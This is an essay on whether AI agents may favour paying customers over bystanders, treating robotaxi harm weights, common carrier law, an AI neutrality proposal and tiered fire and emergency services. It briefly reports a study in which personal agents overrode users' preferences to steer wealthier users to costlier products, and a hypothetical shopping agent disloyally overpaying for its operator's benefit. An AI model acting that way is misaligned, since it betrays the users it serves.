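# Should AI agents give paying customers priority over third parties?

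## What does it mean for an AI agent to put paying customers first?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world or on computer systems, beyond answering questions. Some agents drive taxis, while others shop, make bookings, bargain over prices or change software. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for a better mobile phone contract. The agent could fetch offers from a price-comparison site, pick one, authorise the switch and cancel the old contract. Somebody usually pays for such work through a fare, a purchase or a subscription, but the work can also affect people who have paid nothing. Whether the agent may treat those people worse because they haven't paid depends heavily on what "worse" means, which could be anything from a longer wait for a taxi to a broken leg.

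A woman pays for a ride in a driverless taxi while a man cycles in the next lane. She is the paying customer. The car acts on her behalf, which makes her its principal, though it also acts for the taxi company. The cyclist is a third party because the car's actions affect him but he is neither its user nor its customer. He is also a bystander because his physical safety is at risk.

A man who pays a monthly subscription for an online assistant asks it to book a table for four at a busy restaurant on Saturday. He is both the principal and the customer. The restaurant and the other people who wanted the table are third parties. The principal is not always the customer, since someone on a free plan pays nothing and an employer may pay for an agent that serves its staff.

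The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has similar roles. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe the third party in agency law as the person on the other side of a transaction, such as a seller. The cyclist is a third party in a looser sense, because nobody is doing business with him. Agency law also requires an agent to be loyal, which means putting its principal's interests ahead of its own. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $450 and $425 but buys it at $450 because the company running the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. So "customer first" can mean that the customer comes before the company running the agent. Loyalty in this sense doesn't determine how the customer ranks against a stranger, though Riedl and Desai say the agent should be loyal except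 where its actions would break the law.

### Four kinds of priority

The most familiar kind of priority is better or faster service. In June, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced Waymo Premier, a $29.99-a-month membership that it offers by invitation in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Members get priority when the system matches riders to cars, 10% back on every trip, early access in new cities and up to five free cancellations a month. When there aren't enough cars, other riders presumably wait a little longer.

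An agent can also take its customer's side in a bargain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents built on the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, with no human stepping in once trading began. In two of the market's four versions, Anthropic randomly assigned each person's agent a large model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did.

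Nobody in that experiment paid for the better model, but AI companies do sell stronger models at higher prices, so the result gives some idea of what customers could get by paying for a higher service tier. Instructions to haggle aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. Anthropic's more controlled follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), also found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The other party to the bargain loses out, but can at least refuse the deal.

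An agent can also put its customer first by taking a scarce place that someone else would have had. Riedl and Desai point to bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. This raises the price for diners the restaurant may want to cultivate, and leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody turns up. An assistant that books a Saturday table for its subscriber the moment it becomes free is doing a milder version of the same thing. The people who miss out lose only one dinner, but they never dealt with the agent and may not know it got there first.

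Finally, an agent can shift a risk of injury onto someone else. When the taxi swerves to protect its passenger, the cyclist becomes more likely to end up in hospital. Online, the nearest equivalent is usually damage to other people's systems. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it for other users. The company cannot tell whose account is behind the traffic. A bystander cannot refuse a deal or try another restaurant, and money may not repair the loss, so an argument that justifies a quicker pickup is not enough by itself to justify a swerve.

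These kinds of priority can overlap. Waymo sells Premier members a quicker pickup. If a company instead sold quicker journeys, and its cars saved time by leaving cyclists less room, the faster service would make cyclists less safe.

### Who is compared with whom

"Customers first" also leaves unclear who customers are put ahead of. It could mean putting a customer ahead of a stranger, as with the taxi passenger and the cyclist, or a premium customer ahead of a basic one, as with Waymo Premier. The second kind of priority would also arise in a market where richer people sent better agents to bargain with poorer people's agents.

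The oddest case is one where the taxi must choose between two passing cyclists, and one of them has a monthly plan with the taxi company that the car can detect from her phone. If the car steers towards the other cyclist for that reason, it reduces her risk by increasing his, which looks a lot like selling her protection, since she isn't riding in the taxi.

A reason for giving someone priority in one comparison may not apply in another. A taxi company has promised to carry all its passengers safely, whether they are on the basic or premium plan, and that might be a reason to take special care of them. It has made no such promise to either cyclist. Someone could therefore consistently hold that passengers deserve extra protection, but that premium passengers deserve no more of it than other passengers.

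### The harm-weight rule

A simple decision rule makes the injury case precise. For each action open to it, the agent takes every person the action could affect and multiplies three numbers: the probability that the person comes to harm, the severity of the harm, and a harm weight, which says how much that person's harm counts. It adds up the results and chooses the action with the lowest total. In symbols, the total for an action *a* is

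$$H(a)=\sum_i w_i \, p_i(a) \, s_i(a)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of person *i*, $p_i(a)$ the probability of harm to that person and $s_i(a)$ its severity. If all the weights are equal, everybody's injuries count the same.

Suppose the taxi must either brake or swerve. Braking exposes the passenger to a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious injury and the cyclist to none. Swerving exposes the cyclist to a 3 in 1,000 risk of an equally serious injury and the passenger to none. The severity and the weight given to the cyclist are both fixed at 1, and only the weight given to the passenger varies.

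| Passenger's weight | Total for braking | Total for swerving | Choice | Expected injuries in 10,000 such events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | Brake | 10 passengers |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.003 | Brake | 10 passengers |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.003 | Tie | Depends on the tie-break |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.003 | Swerve | 30 cyclists |

Any passenger weight above 3 makes the car protect its passengers instead of the cyclists. Over 10,000 such events, that means 30 injured cyclists instead of 10 injured passengers. At a weight of 4, the car will accept up to four expected cyclist injuries to prevent one passenger injury.

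Only the ratio between the weights matters. Weighting the passenger at 4 and the cyclist at 1 gives the same choices as weighting the passenger at 1 and the cyclist at one quarter, so a company could not defend itself by claiming that it values its customers more but discounts nobody. A passenger weight of 1.5 changes nothing in this example, but it reverses every similar choice in which the cyclist's risk is between 1 and 1.5 times the passenger's. If the company gave basic riders a weight of 2 and premium riders a weight of 4, the car would brake when carrying a basic rider and swerve when carrying a premium one, so the same cyclist's risk would rise from zero to 3 in 1,000 because of the passenger's monthly plan.

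Risk analysis ordinarily multiplies the magnitude of a bad outcome by its probability. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, illustrates this with a Google patent in which a self-driving car, stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light, considers changing lanes to see better. The patent's example scores hitting a pedestrian at 100,000 and being hit by an oncoming vehicle at 20,000, then multiplies each score by its probability. Goodall warns that these numbers are only examples and may not match anything in use. Each score is a single number, so an outsider could not tell how much of it reflects the severity of the injury and how much the importance of the victim. The table also counts a passenger's convenience in the same sum as a pedestrian's life, with a penalty of 50 for interfering with a planned right turn and a total of 6.5 for the four crash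 risks.

Trading safety against a passenger's time is not necessarily wrong, provided both are valued correctly. Goodall cites 2015 figures from the US Department of Transportation that value preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of one person's travel time at $13.30. A minute of the passenger's time is therefore worth about 22 cents, the same as avoiding a 1 in 42 million chance of a death. A car that weighted everyone equally could add at most that much risk to save its passenger a minute.

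Planning algorithms for real cars are more elaborate than this rule. Goodall doubts that a life should have the same value at every level of risk, and suggests that its value should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. A planner could also measure risk by the worst possible outcome instead of the average. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that this choice can change which path ranks best. In principle, then, a company could set every weight at 1 and still favour its passengers, by measuring their risk by the worst case and everyone else's by the average.

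### A weight in software and a driver's reflex

Human drivers also swerve to save themselves, and few people would condemn them for it. A driver has perhaps a second to react and acts on instinct. Goodall observes that automation replaces this instinct with software that programmers may have written years before the crash. Whoever sets a passenger weight of 4 has had time to think and can calculate beforehand that 30 cyclists will be injured, but not who they will be.

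A fleet running the same software also leans the same way every time, whereas some human drivers brake, some swerve and some freeze. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after its robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Earlier that month, the US road safety regulator had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Neither case involved payment, but a harm weight would spread through a fleet in the same way as these faults, and a bias too slight to notice in one car would show up in a city's injury figures. Shared software also lets engineers correct every car at once. Goodall adds that investigators could trace the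 car's calculation after a crash, which they can't do with a human driver's reflex.

Some philosophers doubt that cars will ever face a choice like the one between braking and swerving. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it, and Rebecca Davnall's argument that for a car in working order, hard braking is always safer than swerving. Geoff Keeling replies that the cases are idealizations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and help people clarify their priorities even if they never occur.

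Goodall's answer seems stronger here because it doesn't depend on an emergency. Even in ordinary driving, a car distributes risk through its lane position and the room it gives pedestrians. He describes a second patent, in which a car on a freeway between a large truck and a small car moves slightly towards the small car to make a serious crash less likely. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody has consented to this transfer of risk. A payment-based weight could be just as hard to notice if it made the taxi pass cyclists a few centimetres closer when a premium rider is aboard.

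### Does any deployed agent do this?

No deployed agent appears to be publicly known to give more weight to harm to people who pay, and the research literature seems to describe none. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that minimises a score that includes both the danger other road users pose to the car and the danger the car poses to them. Waymo's announcement of Premier covers pickups, prices, access and cancellations, but does not mention how the car drives. This is fairly weak evidence that no agent weights harm by payment, because a company whose agent did so would have little reason to publish it, and the settings commercial cars use to weigh harms are much harder for outsiders to read than the published rules for digital agents.

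An agent could give paying customers extra weight even if nobody wrote that into its instructions. In 325,000 experiments on 13 models, *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that personal agents changed their recommendations based on how wealthy the user seemed, although nobody had told them to. In most cases they overrode the user's preferences and steered wealthier people to more expensive products. The experiments involved users shopping and didn't test harm to bystanders, but they suggest that a company's agents may treat richer and poorer people differently even when their instructions don't mention money.

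## What do common carrier and public utility rules forbid, and do they reach AI?

English and American law has long stopped certain businesses from picking their customers or favouring some of them without good reason. The best known are common carriers, which offer transport or communication to the public and must serve everyone on reasonable terms. Public utilities, such as water and electricity companies, have much the same duties. If any existing law bans treating people worse because they have paid less, it is most likely among these rules. They restrict what a company may give a favoured customer, but they do very little for third parties, such as a cyclist sharing the road with a driverless taxi.

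### From ferrymen to telephone companies

In 1348 a ferryman on the Humber, in northern England, overloaded his boat with horses, and a customer's mare died. Under the usual rules, the king's court should have rejected the case because the customer had no sealed contract and the ferryman had used no force, but it held the ferryman liable. Histories of common carriage sometimes begin with this case, although the ferryman's fault was carrying the mare badly, not refusing to carry her. According to Ray's *Off the Rails*, later courts built on the case. A customer normally had to prove that a tradesman had made a specific promise, but if the tradesman "held himself out", meaning that he offered his services to the public as a regular business, the courts treated the offer itself as a promise to take care. This applied to tailors and blacksmiths as well as carriers.

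Legal historians disagree about how many trades ever had a separate duty to serve everyone. Carriers seem to have had it by 1694, when an English court held one liable for refusing goods and compared him to an innkeeper who refuses a guest. The duty survived for carriers and innkeepers but later died out for any other trades that had it. Judges justified it by pointing to travellers' circumstances. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper had turned away a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. Judge Coleridge answered that travellers most needed to get in late at night, especially in the days when robbers worked the roads.

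The best-known statement of the duty comes from *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), in which Lane sued the postmaster, Cotton, over a lost letter containing bearer bonds. Chief Justice Holt thought Cotton was liable because he held a "public office", like an innkeeper or a carrier, and said that anyone in a public employment had to serve the public to the full extent of that employment. An innkeeper could turn people away only for a reason such as having no room. Nachbar's *The Public Network* explains that "public" did not mean "governmental" here, since Cotton drew no salary and lived off the proceeds of the post. Nachbar also criticises Holt for conflating the duty to accept everybody's letters with the duty to pay for any that go missing. A business could owe either duty without the other, and a taxi company, for example, could accept every passenger and still drive dangerously.

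American courts inherited this idea of a public business. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped the price of storing grain in Chicago warehouses. The Court held that a state may regulate private property that is "affected with a public interest". Over the next fifty years, it never found a satisfactory way to tell which businesses met that description. Nachbar quotes a lawyer, Edward Adler, who complained that a business was open to regulation if it was public, and public if it was open to regulation.

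Ray blames *Munn* for the confusion and argues that the older cases contained two fairly clear tests. A business became a carrier if it offered to carry people or physical goods for the general public. It also took on similar duties if it used a privilege that only government can grant, such as a legal monopoly, public funding or the power to take private land for its tracks and wires. Railroads passed both tests. Telegraph companies passed only the second, because they strung their wires across other people's land but carried no goods.

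Congress wrote the railroads' duties into law in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The Act banned any "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage" to a particular person, and required railroads to publish their prices and charge exactly those prices. Congress later modelled the Communications Act of 1934 on it. According to the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington, section 201 of the 1934 Act requires carriers to provide service on reasonable request and at just and reasonable rates, and section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination in charges or services. The court also calls the Act's definition of a common carrier "unsatisfyingly circular", so the Act did not fully resolve the problem in *Munn*.

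Utilities have also had to expand their service. Nachbar notes that a water company must supply the homes it already reaches and extend its pipes as a town grows. A shop that sells bottled water has neither duty, which suggests to him that these rules apply to transporting a commodity more than to the commodity itself.

### Three steps, and a carload of horses

None of these laws bans all unequal treatment. The D.C. Circuit's *Competitive Telecommunications Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993) sets out the test for discrimination under section 202 in three steps:

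1. Are the two services alike?
2. If they are, does the carrier charge different prices for them?
3. If it does, is the difference reasonable?

Services are alike if customers see them as doing the same job and would choose between them on cost alone. The carrier cannot cite the price difference as proof that the services are unlike, because that would justify any price discrimination. The second step also covers more than price, so a carrier that gives one customer better service at the same price has discriminated just as much as one that gives her a discount.

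In that case, AT&T was selling large businesses custom packages of telephone services for less than the services would have cost separately, and its rivals objected. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, gave three reasons for treating a package as a different service. The court rejected two of them, holding that network monitoring and having AT&T set everything up were extras and therefore a discount in another form. It accepted the third, that package customers gave up control over how AT&T routed their traffic, because some businesses cared about that control enough to refuse the package. The packages were therefore a different product, and the inquiry ended at the first step. The court added that there was no unlawful discrimination so long as any customer who wanted a package could have it on the same terms.

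A much older case shows what happens when a carrier does not offer everyone the same terms. In January 1906, a breeder named Kirby wanted to ship a carload of expensive horses from Illinois to a sale at Madison Square Garden. He paid the ordinary published rate of $170.60, and the railroad promised to connect his car with the Horse Special, a fast train that ran three times a week. The railroad missed the connection, the horses reached New York 48 hours late and in no condition to be sold, and a jury awarded Kirby damages.

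The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 1912. It held that a railroad may charge more for guaranteeing a particular train, because it takes on more risk than when it merely promises a reasonable time, but it must publish the price and offer the guarantee to everyone. Kirby had a guarantee that other shippers could not get, so the contract was illegal and he could not enforce it, even though he hadn't known what the published rates included. In a later case about a promise to supply railroad cars on a named day, the Court held that nobody had to prove a preference had resulted, because the special promise was itself a preference.

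Secret deals are not always unlawful, however. Verizon's sales staff in Cleveland used to offer unadvertised free minutes or cheaper phones to customers who haggled. Jacqueline Orloff got several of these concessions but complained that other people got better ones. In the D.C. Circuit's *Jacqueline Orloff v. Federal Communications Commission and United States of America* (2003), Verizon won at the third step. It had treated similar customers differently, but five network operators were competing in Cleveland, none had market power, and dissatisfied customers could switch. The Commission had also stopped mobile carriers from filing fixed prices by then, so there was no official price to depart from. The court noted that Verizon still could not refuse customers of a certain race or income bracket, and that the answer might change for rural customers with little choice of carrier.

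If a taxi company counted as a carrier, the test would probably come out as follows.

| What the company does | Alike? | Different treatment? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells quicker pickups to anyone at a published price | Probably not | Yes | Usually, even if a court finds the services alike |
| Quietly gives one corporate client quicker pickups at the ordinary fare | Yes | Yes | No, unless competition excuses it |
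| Lets riders haggle over fares in a city with several rival fleets | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Passes cyclists more closely when a premium rider is aboard | The cyclist has bought nothing to compare | | |

Waymo Premier falls between the first two rows. Its public price would have satisfied the judges in Kirby's case, but its invitation-only membership would not have. Waymo could reply, as Verizon did, that riders who dislike the arrangement can use another taxi service. That reply would be stronger in cities with more comparable services.

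### Could the rules protect bystanders?

The last row of the table is blank because every step compares one customer with another. Suppose a taxi company's cars swerve towards cyclists to protect premium riders but not basic ones. If the company advertised this and let anyone buy the premium plan, basic riders would have little to complain of under section 202, because they could all upgrade, but cyclists would be in as much danger as before.

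A court would have to read section 202's ban on discrimination very broadly to cover a bystander's physical injury, though the wording gives some support for doing so. According to the U.S. Code's *Discriminations and preferences* (2017), a carrier may not subject "any particular person, class of persons, or locality" to undue prejudice or disadvantage, which could include a cyclist who is not a customer. But the sentence begins with charges and services, and courts have read it in that light. In the AT&T case, the D.C. Circuit described section 202 as a way to stop carriers from giving one user, usually a large one, a discount they would refuse to another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, written when Orloff tried to take her case to the Supreme Court, describes the Act's duties as protecting consumers from "abuses of market power".

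Older courts also protected only a narrow group of people. In *Calye's Case* (1584), the King's Bench said that an innkeeper was liable for his guests' belongings but not for those of a neighbour who was not a traveller. In 1849 a Georgia court held that a health resort was not an inn, because its guests came for the season and could agree terms in advance.

Still, the reasons for a rule can apply to cases its wording doesn't cover. Courts and scholars have offered four main reasons for imposing these duties on a business: it has a monopoly, it sells a necessity, it presents itself as serving everyone, and it uses a public franchise (a privilege granted by government).

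Monopoly seems to justify extending a carrier's duties to bystanders, but it is a shaky explanation of those duties. Verizon escaped liability because Orloff could take her business elsewhere. A cyclist cannot choose which company's taxi pulls up beside her, so she has less choice than a monopolist's customer, however many fleets compete in her city. Competition could even make things worse for her if riders preferred whichever company protected them most aggressively. However, *Lane v. Cotton* suggests that an innkeeper had the same responsibilities even if there were other inns on the road, and Ray thinks courts should stop using market power as a test. The usual remedy for monopoly is also access at a fair price, which doesn't help a cyclist who isn't trying to get a ride.

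Necessity explains even less. Nachbar points out that food, housing and medical care are far more necessary than a night at an inn, yet American sellers of all three may generally choose their customers. The main exceptions have been emergencies, such as the housing shortage in Washington during the First World War. Governments usually deal with necessity by subsidising people who can't afford what they need. Most people need to use the street, but that need alone has never made a carrier responsible for them.

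An innkeeper who hangs up a sign holds himself out as serving anyone who comes in, and judges enforced that promise because travellers were vulnerable. A guest arriving at midnight could not bargain over terms or watch his luggage while he slept. The promise seems not to extend to a bystander, but she is in a worse position than the guest because she never has a chance to bargain. This is a decent moral argument for protecting her, but as a legal argument it would cover too many cases. Ray observes that a surgeon's patients are also vulnerable, yet the courts let the surgeon's special duties lapse while keeping the innkeeper's.

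The franchise argument seems the best of the four. A company that accepts a privilege from the public owes the public something in return, and the public includes people who never buy a ticket. Nachbar cites an 1896 Supreme Court turnpike decision that treated a road as existing for the public benefit even when a private company owned it. Robotaxis run on roads that cyclists help pay for. But delivery vans use those roads too, and Ray has in mind special privileges, such as the power to take land. In the cases Ray describes, the company also had a duty to serve people, not to weigh their injuries equally.

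An equal-treatment rule would also be an odd way to protect safety, because a company could comply by endangering everyone equally. Bystanders need a minimum level of care, which comes from negligence law, as does the higher standard of care that carriers owe their passengers. The franchise argument better supports a condition in a robotaxi permit, such as a ban on weighing harm to people differently depending on what they pay. *Munn* would help justify that condition, since it concerned what a legislature may demand of a private business. It gives a judge much less reason to read the same demand into rules about freight and telephone bills.

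### Search engines, robotaxis and the definition of a carrier

Whether these rules apply to AI depends first on whether AI companies count as carriers. Ohio courts recently decided that question for a similar product, Google's search engine. On 8 June 2021 the state's attorney general, Dave Yost, sued to have Google declared a common carrier, objecting that its search engine favoured Google's own products over competitors'. His office called the lawsuit the first of its kind in the nation. A trial judge dismissed it in August 2025, and a state appeals court agreed on 8 June 2026.

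The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* reproduces much of the opinion. Under Ohio common law, a carrier is a business that transports people or property for hire and offers to do so for all members of the public without distinction. Google did not meet the transport requirement because it does not take something from one person and deliver it unaltered to another. Ohio had compared search to a telephone call. The court accepted that a user's query might resemble one, since it consists of the user's own words, but the state's complaint was about the results page. The court called Google's work on that page "curation and synthesis, not carriage", because Google creates the page itself by choosing, ranking and formatting the results.

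The court also held that Google does not serve the public indifferently in the sense the doctrine requires. Courts have traditionally asked whether a carrier's rates are fair, but search is free to users, so there was no rate to examine. Any order against discrimination would have to govern what the results say. The court thought such an order might conflict with federal communications law and would raise serious problems under the First Amendment, which protects a private company's choices about which speech to present. The court did not deny Google's enormous influence, but *Munn* had upheld a statute, and Ohio's legislature had passed none for search engines.

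The opinion's reasoning about transport is more convincing than its reasoning about price. Whether a business takes all comers depends on whom it turns away, not on what it charges, and Google answers queries from practically anyone. An inn that lodged travellers for free would still be holding itself out to them. In *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, Goldman (2026) calls the opinion "thorough and persuasive" and suspects that Ohio will lose interest in the case now that Yost has left office. Goldman has opposed this kind of lawsuit for years, though, and the Volokh Conspiracy post's author discloses that Google commissioned a 2012 paper in which he himself defended its right to choose its search results.

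Goldman also wonders, mostly as a joke, whether someone will next claim that AI outputs are common carriage. That claim should fail under the Ohio court's reasoning, because an assistant that composes an answer is even less like a carrier delivering a parcel than a search engine is. Subscriptions would fill one gap in Ohio's case, though, because a court could review their price. An agent that only delivers its user's message word for word looks more like a carrier. The court remarked that Gmail seems closer to a carrier than search does, although it noted that a federal appeals court had doubted even that. An Ohio appeals court also cannot settle the question for other states.

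Robotaxis are a much easier fit because they physically carry people for fares, and Nachbar lists taxis among the businesses that have long had to serve without discrimination. But the operator must also offer its cars to everybody. A company whose app lets anyone in the city order a ride probably does, while one still admitting only selected riders in a new city probably doesn't yet. Ray's franchise test adds little here because, as with the cyclist, using an ordinary road is not a special privilege.

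California regulates paid robotaxi rides through its Public Utilities Commission, which in 2023 allowed Waymo to charge for driverless trips throughout San Francisco. The companies operate there under permits for charter-party carriers, a class that also includes limousine firms. The permit alone doesn't show whether they are common carriers. Ray stresses that the common-law duty applies without any legislation, so a court could look past the permit to how the company does business. If the court found that the company was a common carrier, a well-behaved passenger refused without good reason could sue, but the finding wouldn't help the cyclist.

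### The proposal for AI neutrality

A legislature could avoid the argument over definitions by writing a new rule for AI companies. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report from Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, proposes one for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The proposed rule resembles net neutrality, which bars broadband providers from favouring some internet traffic over the rest.

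Their main example is Windsurf, a startup that sold an AI coding agent that ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was withdrawing direct access to some Claude models, and some frustrated users switched to Windsurf's competitors. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, added that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point to Anthropic's own coding agent as another possible motive. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf never went through.

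They attach a draft statute whose main clause borrows heavily from section 202. The clause forbids a model provider to discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated customers" in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. A provider could not give scarce computing power first to companies in which it has a stake, or charge customers for switching to a rival model. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing or prioritising service. Service tiers at different prices would remain legal unless the tiers themselves were unreasonable. Kirby lost under broadly the same rule, which lets a provider sell speed if it does so openly.

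One objection is that AI companies already compete hard, so a badly treated customer can go elsewhere. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader holds power for only a few months but long enough to do lasting damage. Customers do appear to switch. In Ramzanali and Rajan's figures, OpenAI's share of business spending on access to these models fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40%. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88%, which makes the market very different from Cleveland's, where none of the five mobile networks had market power. A startup that loses its main model at five days' notice may also lose its customers before it can adapt to another model.

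The phrase "similarly situated" is a less obvious weakness in the proposal. Ramzanali and Rajan write that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule. Anthropic would surely have answered that a company its chief rival was about to buy was not similarly situated to its other customers. The draft bars a provider from favouring several kinds of customer, including companies it owns, invests in or partners with, but it doesn't say whether a provider may refuse to supply a competitor. A court would have to decide, and the startup would be without access to the provider's model in the meantime.

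Nachbar also reports that critics of neutrality rules for broadband argued the rules would weaken the incentive to build networks. He accepts that such duties reduce the incentive to produce at the margin, and they would presumably do the same for AI models. The free-speech problem that troubled the Ohio court is less serious here, since a rule about prices and access doesn't dictate how a company ranks opinions.

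The draft protects third parties even less than section 202 does. It copies the ban on undue preference but omits the ban on subjecting "any particular person" to undue prejudice, which was the wording most useful to third parties. If a customer's price-monitoring agent floods another company's website with queries, that company has no claim under the draft because it never bought access to the model.

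The draft could even make outsiders slightly less safe. Ramzanali and Rajan want providers to remain free to cut off customers who use a model for fraud or attacks. But under their exceptions clause, nothing in the statute requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". This excuses providers from acting against such activity, when it should have allowed them to act. A provider that cut off a customer whose agent was attacking strangers would have to argue that its discrimination was reasonable. It would probably win, but a cautious company might wait longer before acting.

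## What happened when essential services were sold in tiers?

The undue discrimination test lets a carrier sell faster service to anyone who will pay for it. People have objected more to such sales when the service was firefighting and, more surprisingly, when it was loading web pages. Someone who doesn't pay may be refused help, wait longer or end up in danger, but public anger has only loosely matched how serious the consequences were. It seems to have depended as much on whether the seller could easily have helped and whether the paying customers were using up a shared resource.

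### A $75 fire subscription

Gene Cranick lived just outside South Fulton, a city in Obion County, Tennessee. The county had no fire service of its own, but the city's fire department covered rural homes for $75 a year. Cranick forgot to pay. On 29 September 2010, his grandson was burning trash near the house and the fire spread. According to MSNBC's *No pay, no spray* (2010), Cranick called 911, learned that he wasn't on the list, and offered to pay whatever it took. The department refused. Its firefighters came later to protect the property of a neighbour who had paid, and Cranick said they sprayed the fence line and watched his house burn. The family lost all their possessions, three dogs and a cat.

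The mayor, David Crocker, said that rural residents could accept the service or not. He argued that if the department took payment on the spot, only people whose houses were on fire would pay. The president of the firefighters' union called the decision "incredibly irresponsible" and said firefighters shouldn't have to check a list before getting in their trucks.

Crocker had a point about money, since a fire station costs as much to run in a year without fires as in a year with them. That justifies charging late payers a lot, but not letting their houses burn. After a second house burned under the same policy in 2011, South Fulton began serving non-subscribers and billing them afterwards, according to the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Fire Service in Tennessee*.

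Billing non-subscribers doesn't entirely solve the mayor's problem, because going without a subscription can still be cheaper. In Blount County, according to the commission, a subscription costs $110 a year, while a non-subscriber pays $2,200 per call, plus $1,100 an hour after the first two hours. If one house in 300 needs a visit of two hours or less from the fire crew each year, a household that never subscribes pays about $7 a year on average. A call would have to cost $33,000 for that average to match the subscription price, and few families could pay that. Taxes avoid this problem because everyone contributes. Of the 731 fire departments in Tennessee, 402 rely mainly on taxes and only 21 mainly on fees.

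The fire department refused to help Cranick, but it hadn't started the fire, and his neighbour's subscription hadn't made his house more likely to burn. People were appalled anyway, probably in part because a crew with water was standing at the fence while he offered to pay.

### Emergency rooms treat first and bill later

American hospitals used to turn away some uninsured patients, or send them to public hospitals while they were still in danger. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, which covers hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. These hospitals must examine anyone who comes to the emergency room asking for treatment. If they find an emergency, they must stabilise the patient or arrange a suitable transfer, and they may not delay any of this to ask about insurance.

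The hospital can still send a bill, and the Act doesn't require it to keep treating a patient who is stable. An uninsured man with cancer can therefore get help for a sudden bleed but not a course of chemotherapy. Patients often wait for hours, but staff rank them by urgency, so an uninsured man with chest pain goes in before a well-insured woman with a sprained wrist.

South Fulton's later policy works in much the same way and has a similar funding problem. Congress did not set aside money for patients who never pay, so hospitals have to cover the cost from other income. Still, the basic duty is widely accepted, and it shows that a service can charge for its work without checking who has paid before responding to an emergency.

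### Private crews in the Los Angeles fires

In January 2025, fires destroyed more than 12,000 buildings in Los Angeles County but left a luxury shopping mall in Pacific Palisades largely intact. Its owner, the billionaire developer Rick Caruso, had brought in private firefighters from Arizona, and he called in private water trucks after nearby hydrants lost pressure or ran dry. Keith Wasserman, a property investor, asked on X for private firefighters as his neighbourhood burned and promised to "pay any amount". Arango and Kamin (2025) report that a two-person crew can cost $3,000 a day, and 20 firefighters with four trucks can cost $10,000 a day.

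Most private firefighting companies won't work directly for homeowners. *Private firefighters are helping out in LA wildfires* (Wamsley, 2025) found that insurers are their main private customers. The insurer USAA includes the service in its standard home policies in 15 states. The crews spend most of their time clearing gutters and taping over vents to keep embers out. Many insurers that offer the service exclude flats, townhouses and mobile homes.

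David Torgerson, who runs one of the companies, argues that extra crews save more houses at no cost to taxpayers. Caruso said his own firefighters had also tried and failed to save nearby homes. Brian Rice, the head of California's largest firefighters' organisation, told Arango and Kamin that his members consider private crews "a liability" because most of those crews have trained for forests, not city streets. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, wondered whether people with private protection would keep supporting taxes for public firefighting.

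If a private crew brings its own people and water, the neighbours get no less help than before, and they may even benefit, because a house that doesn't catch fire can't spread it next door. But another company owner told Arango and Kamin that his teams often drained swimming pools and then refilled from public hydrants. If that lowered the pressure for a public fire engine nearby, one customer's payment would put somebody else's house in more danger. There were reports of private crews using public water during the Los Angeles fires, but little evidence that they caused the shortage. City and county firefighters were already putting heavy demands on the hydrants.

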